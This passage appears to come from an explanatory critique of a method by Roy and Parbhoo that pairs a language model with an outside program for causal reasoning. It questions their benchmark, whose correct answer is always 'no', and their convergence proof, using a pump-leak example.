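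Using the outside program raised GLM-5.1's F1 score from 34.2 to 93.2 on Corr2Cause, a test that describes correlations in words and asks which causal claims must follow. Such a large gain with the same model shows that the division of labour helped. A small model trained specifically for the test had scored 92.0. Roy and Parbhoo also report large gains on their own test with up to 24 variables, but the correct answer to every question in it is "no", so a program that always answered "no" would get a perfect score.

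Their "interventions" are questions to the language model and change nothing in the world. The convergence proof assumes that each answer is right more than half the time, but a model that is wrong about pumps will probably be wrong every time someone asks. At the plant, each answer that pressure causes leaks would multiply the odds by 9, so two such answers would move p from 0.5 to 0.99 without any test on a pump. If the same outside program instead used daily leak measurements from a real trial, each day would typically multiply the odds by about 1.25.
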